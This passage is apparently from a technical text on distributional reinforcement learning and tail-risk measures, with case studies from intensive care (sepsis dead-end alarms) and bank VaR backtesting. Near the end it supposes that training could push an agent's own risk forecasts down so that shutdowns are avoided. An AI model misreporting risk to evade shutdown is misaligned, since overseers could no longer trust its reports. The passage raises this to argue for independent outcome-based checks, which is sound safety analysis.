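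Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could freeze a policy in a simulator, learn its return distribution, and check the tail with thousands of rollouts. Each participant would see the tail risk as a CVaR, a dotplot or a plain sentence. They would estimate how often the disaster happens and how bad it is, then decide whether to let the system run. Their bonus would depend on the outcome. Some reports should be false, to test whether participants notice. If 60% of participants made the right decision with one display and 75% with another, about 150 people per display would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

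## Records from use: intensive care and banking

Hospitals and banks keep records of real harm, so researchers can compare predicted risks with what later happened. Hospital researchers have applied learned return distributions only to patients whose treatment was over. Banks have reported estimated losses to managers and regulators for decades, and supervisors act on those reports, but the estimates come from market models, not reinforcement learning.

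### Looking for dead ends in sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) introduced a way to search sepsis patients' treatment records for dead ends, states from which a patient will die whatever the doctors do next. The method learned only mean returns, which Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) replaced with return distributions in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

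They used the records of 6,188 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, 836 of whom died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. Each hour, the doctors had chosen one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure, which makes 25 possible treatments. The alarm works as follows:

1. A network condenses the patient's history of 42 measurements into a state.
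2. For each of the 25 treatments, a second network predicts the distribution of a return that is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. A third predicts a return that is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Both are implicit quantile networks, and neither return is discounted.
3. The program draws 1,000 returns from each distribution and averages the lowest ones to get the CVaR.
4. It takes the median CVaR over the 25 treatments for each network. If the death figure is at or below −0.5 and the survival figure is at or below 0.5, the alarm goes off.

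The program can also warn against a single treatment if both of that treatment's figures fall below their thresholds.

On average, warnings came about 10 hours earlier than with the older method. However, the new alarm was also much more sensitive at most tail levels, and a more sensitive alarm will nearly always go off earlier, so the earlier warnings alone do not show that the new method is better.

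The two methods differ in sensitivity because the outcome is binary. If a patient dies with probability $p$, an accurate death network gives a CVaR of $-\min(p/\alpha, 1)$, as in the success-or-failure case in the theory section. This reaches −0.5 when $p$ is half the tail level, so at a tail level of 10% the new alarm should go off at a 5% risk of death. The older method's threshold of −0.15 for the mean corresponds to a 15% risk. An accurate survival network would give a CVaR of $1 - \min(p/\alpha, 1)$, which crosses 0.5 at the same risk as the death network's alarm, so the second network is useful only as a check on the first one's errors.

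The last column of the table is calculated from the alarm rates that Killian and colleagues report for 167 test patients who died and about 1,070 who survived.

| Alarm | Risk that should trigger it | Flagged among those who died | Flagged among survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method (mean) | 15% | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New, 5% tail level | 2.5% | 95% | 80% | 16% |
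| New, 10% tail level | 5% | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| New, 50% tail level | 25% | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New, 100% tail level (mean) | 50% | 58% | 16% | 36% |

At the 5% tail level, the alarm finds nearly everyone who will die, but it flags four out of five survivors too. An alarm therefore raises a doctor's estimate of the risk of death only from 13.5%, the death rate among all test patients, to 16%. The alarms also came earlier by a similar amount for survivors and for patients who died. A fairer test of the 10 hours would set both methods to flag the same share of survivors, then compare how early they warn.

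Some of those false alarms may have been justified, because a flagged patient who survived may have been in real danger until the treatment worked. No one can tell from the records what would have happened without it. But a nurse who gets an alarm for most patients will probably stop responding to the alarms, even when they are justified.

### What the distribution added

Killian and colleagues learned return distributions and also added a training penalty that makes predictions more conservative by lowering predicted returns, mainly for treatments that are rare in the records. They tested both changes separately using the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds. The AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random patient who died as being at higher risk than a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

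| | Means only | Distributions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Either change alone gives most of the improvement. With the penalty in place, adding distributions raises the AUC by only 0.022. With 167 deaths in the test set, an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.02, though a comparison on the same patients is somewhat more precise. The paper also describes the distributional scores inconsistently, as averages over the tail levels in one passage and as the best result at any tail level in another. If the second description is right, the distributional versions were given an advantage, because their scores are the best of 50 results on the test patients and the other versions had only one result each.

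Retraining on less data gives another reason for doubt. The full method scored 0.706 with a quarter of the training data, 0.699 with half, 0.702 with three quarters and 0.791 with all of it. A gain of 0.09 after no earlier gain suggests that tuning or luck can change the score by much more than 0.022.

In this task, a perfect return distribution contains no more information than the probability of death. The new method beat the older one at every tail level, including 100%, where the CVaR is the mean. The distributions may have helped the networks learn, as they seem to in Atari games, but that isn't evidence that anyone got more information from the tail than they would have from the mean.

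The predicted risks also seem too high. At a tail level of 100%, the alarm should go off when the predicted risk of death reaches 50%. If the predictions were accurate, at least half of the flagged patients should have died, but only 36% did. The comparison isn't exact, because the alarm uses the median treatment and the doctors may have chosen a better one. But the training also pushes predicted risks up, because the penalty lowers predicted returns and every training batch contained a guaranteed share of deaths to make up for their rarity. Doctors can use the predictions to rank patients but shouldn't read them as probabilities.

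### Still no trial with clinicians

No doctor used these warnings to treat anyone. Killian and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and warn against using it alone to deny patients treatment. The name "dead end" increases that danger. If doctors gave up on flagged patients, more of those patients would die, and the warnings would then look correct in the records.

As early as 2021, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* combined C51-style distributions with several separately trained networks, so that clinicians could see the range of outcomes for each sepsis treatment and how uncertain the model was.

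The closest later work with clinicians concerns insulin. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a system on the records of 5,228 patients and compared its hourly doses with those of doctors and nurse practitioners for 20 other patients. Two senior intensive care doctors, who didn't know the source of each set of doses, rated the system's doses at least as highly as those of senior colleagues for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. This is encouraging evidence about the doses, but the raters judged past cases and didn't judge the predicted distributions behind the doses.

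The results also illustrate the selection problem described in the theory sections. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and picked the one with the best estimated return on the internal test patients. Its estimated return was 1.29 higher than the clinicians' for those patients, but only 0.39 higher for patients from other hospitals. Differences between hospitals may explain some of the drop, but picking the best of 200 models on the same test data would produce a drop even without them.

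In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address an earlier stage, when a hospital wants to estimate a new treatment policy's return distribution from records of the old one. They prove that estimating the whole distribution takes no more data than conventional methods need for the mean alone. But that guarantee is for the Wasserstein distance, so the error in a 1% CVaR can still be 100 times that distance.

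Intensive care also provides a real example of a reward that omits a harm. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used the records of 47,144 stays. A policy trained only to reduce pain favoured actions associated with higher mortality in the 30 days after discharge, while a policy that also valued survival was associated with lower mortality. Even a perfect distribution of future pain would not have shown the higher mortality. The study lists trials with clinicians as future work.

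### How supervisors check a bank's VaR

Banks have a much longer record of real use. Since the late 1990s, large banks have been able to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. A higher risk estimate means the bank must hold more capital, so supervisors need a way to tell whether the model is right.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a check for banks' loss forecasts. Each day, the bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, known as the 99% value at risk (VaR). A day with a larger loss is a breach, and the supervisor counts the breaches over the last 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four breaches put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone.

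If breaches are independent and each day has a breach with probability $p$, the chance of a green result is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{250-k}$$

For a sound model, $p$ is 1%. The table compares it with four faulty ones.

| True breach rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
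| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter boundary would catch more faulty models but also penalise more sound ones, which is why the Basel Committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark. In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the bank's capital requirement unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic. Under the 1996 rules, the multiplier applied to the VaR rose from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85 in the yellow zone, and to 4 in the red.

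Counting breaches ignores their size, just as VaR does. If a trading desk loses 100 on 0.9% of days and nothing on the rest, its correct 99% VaR is zero, and it will usually be in the green zone. The Basel Committee says that losses far beyond the VaR are more worrying than narrow breaches, but the zones don't reflect this.

### Too cautious, then not cautious enough

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, compared the forecasts of six large US banks with their trading results, mostly between January 1998 and March 2000. Across the six banks, losses exceeded the forecasts less than half as often as expected, but nearly all of these breaches fell in three months, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed.

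| Period | Days, all banks together | Expected breaches | Actual breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 1998 | 385 | 3.9 | 14 |
| All other days | 3,255 | 32.6 | 2 |

The breaches were also large. At one bank, the losses on three breach days exceeded the VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of its daily results.

The banks' models covered thousands of market prices and tens of thousands of positions. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared them with a standard statistical model that used only each bank's past profits and losses. The simpler model did about as well in the formal tests, with lower VaRs at five of the six banks. In the 1998 crisis, its VaRs rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had breaches, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. The simpler model adjusted faster because it gave more weight to recent volatility, whereas regulation required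 the banks to use at least a year of market data.

Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found two breaches in 7,354 trading days at the country's six largest banks, compared with an expected 74. They estimate that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%, partly because the banks underestimated how far gains in one part of the business offset losses in another. Adding up separate risk figures ignores this effect, as the theory section explained.

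Fees are another cause. A bank's daily result often includes commissions, while its VaR covers only changes in the value of its positions. If a bank has a VaR of 20, loses 23 on its positions and earns 5 in fees, it records a loss of 18 and no breach. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average breach rate rose to nearly 1%. The mismatch can also hide a faulty model, as Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found with bank data and simulations.

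Bank models underestimated risk during the financial crisis, though they had erred on the side of safety before it. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large US banks from the early 2000s onward. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no breaches, and their average VaRs were roughly twice as large as they needed to be. Afterwards, three banks had breaches on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. At those two banks, the average VaR was at most 30% of the loss it was supposed to estimate.

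Most of the banks estimated VaR by applying past market movements to their current positions. They used one to five years of data, so calm years still dominated the estimates long after the crisis began. Averaged over the whole period, the breach rates of four of the five banks were statistically consistent with 1%. A model that is wrong in both calm and turbulent periods can easily produce such an average. A bank with no breaches on 1,000 calm days and 12 on 250 turbulent ones, for example, has an overall rate of 0.96%.

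### Incentives to report low risk

A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, until the breaches catch up with it. Suppose its daily results follow a bell curve, and it reports a VaR that it will breach on 3% of days instead of 1%. Its VaR falls from 2.33 standard deviations to 1.88, or by 19%. It also gets more breaches, which raise its average multiplier from about 3.05 to 3.63. Its average capital requirement is then 1.88 × 3.63 = 6.8 standard deviations, against 7.1 for an honest bank. The penalties take back most of the saving but not all of it, and they arrive later than the saving does. (This leaves out other sanctions, such as a ban on using the model.)

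Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for under-reporting at 15 large banks between 2002 and 2012. On average the banks had 0.62 breaches a quarter, almost exactly what a sound model would produce. Because caution at some banks could offset under-reporting at others in this average, the researchers also compared breaches with each bank's need to save capital. A bank short of capital may take less risk, which should lower both its VaR and its losses, but if it reported its VaR honestly it would still have breaches on 1% of days. The comparison therefore separates taking risk from misreporting it, as the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) explains. Breaches became more frequent after a bank's capital fell, which suggests that banks under-reported risk when they had the most to gain.

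The best-known case of a convenient model change is JPMorgan's. In January 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office held a large and growing portfolio of credit derivatives, and its VaR had gone over the limit. According to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the bank temporarily raised the limit, then switched the office to a new VaR model. The new model halved the office's reported VaR overnight, from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio was no safer, but the office was back under its limit and kept adding to its positions. The bank returned to the old model in May, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

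The office that took the risk had also developed the model used to measure it. A simple precaution would have been to run both models side by side and keep the old limit until someone outside the office had explained why their results differed. A fixed limit on VaR also does little to constrain risk if a new model can change the measured VaR.

Some incentives instead encourage banks to overstate their risk. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, notes that supervisors penalise too many breaches but never too few. A bank that doubts its own model may therefore err on the side of caution, and in the study by Berkowitz and O'Brien the three most cautious banks were the ones with less modelling experience. Such a bank has to hold extra capital, and its managers lose a useful measure of how much risk they are taking.

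### From VaR to expected shortfall

After the crisis, the Basel Committee replaced the 99% VaR with the 97.5% expected shortfall (the 2.5% CVaR, for returns) as the basis for the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models. The two measures are almost the same for a bell curve, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For the trading desk that loses 100 on 0.9% of days, the VaR is zero but the expected shortfall is 0.009 × 100 / 0.025 = 36.

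The backtest still counts breaches of VaR because they are easy to count, whereas expected shortfall can't be scored against outcomes on its own (the elicitability problem). The Basel Committee's current rules, published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), keep the same three zones. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red, the same proportional increase as before. The committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also covers backtests of individual trading desks, which make it harder for one desk's caution to hide another's errors.

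Countries have adopted the change at different speeds. Canada and Japan introduced the new rules by 2024. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU start to January 2027. US regulators published a proposal in 2023, which banks strongly opposed. Even where the rules apply, expected shortfall sets capital only for banks that use their own approved models, while other banks follow a standard formula.

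Expected shortfall is the better measure, but it is still hard to estimate, because the worst 2.5% of a 250-day trading year is only about six days. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from the banks' past results. Their estimates were close to the actual average breach before the crisis but too low during it.

### What carries over to learned agents

The case for outside checks applies most directly to agents. A developer who needs approval for an agent has a reason to prefer a low risk figure, just as a bank that needs to save capital does. Training could also produce low figures without anyone intending it. If an agent loses reward whenever its own risk forecast triggers a shutdown, and training can adjust the forecast to earn more reward, the forecast will tend to fall. The network that predicts risk should therefore learn only from outcomes, and someone other than the developer should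 compare its forecasts with what happened. A crude model based only on past outcomes is a useful benchmark, as it was for the banks.

Robot operators could also bear the burden of proof, as banks do. A bank in the yellow zone has to explain its breaches, and the main explanations the Basel Committee lists are a programming error, an imprecise model, bad luck or a change in the market, and trades made after the forecast. An operator could sort a robot's unexpectedly bad runs in a similar way, since a crash after a sensor fault needs a different repair from one after an inaccurate forecast.

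Breaches are likely to cluster for agents too. A fleet of delivery robots may have no trouble all summer, then ten bad runs on the first icy morning. Those ten runs are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and the summer runs provide almost no evidence about how the robots handle ice. An overseer should look at breach rates separately for different conditions and check how quickly the forecasts change when conditions do.

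Distributional agents can be tested more thoroughly than the banks' models because they predict the whole distribution of returns. Berkowitz and O'Brien regret that banks forecast only one point of the distribution, since a full forecast would allow much stronger tests. If an agent's predictions are right, about a tenth of its actual returns will fall in each tenth of the predicted distribution. With 250 runs, that is about 25 in each tenth, so a badly shaped distribution shows up quickly. However, this mostly tests the middle of the distribution, and errors in the extreme tail are harder to detect. Suppose returns should fall below a limit only once in 1,000 runs. Over 250 runs, a sound model has a 78% chance of no breaches, and a model with five times the expected rate of breaches still has a 29% chance of none.

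A bank also gets a new result every day to compare with its forecast, which many agents don't. An agent that makes a forecast at each of a task's 1,000 steps is forecasting the same ending every time, so those forecasts aren't 1,000 independent tests. If each task takes a month, one agent needs about 21 years to produce 250 results. A fleet of 250 agents could produce them in a month, but only under that month's conditions.

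Intervention makes the comparison harder still. If an overseer stops a robot because its forecast looks bad, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Banks can get around this because market prices don't depend much on whether a particular bank kept its positions. The Basel Committee asks banks to calculate what they would have gained or lost by leaving the previous evening's positions unchanged. Doing the same for a stopped robot, or for a patient whose doctor has changed the treatment, would require a simulator good enough to continue from that moment.
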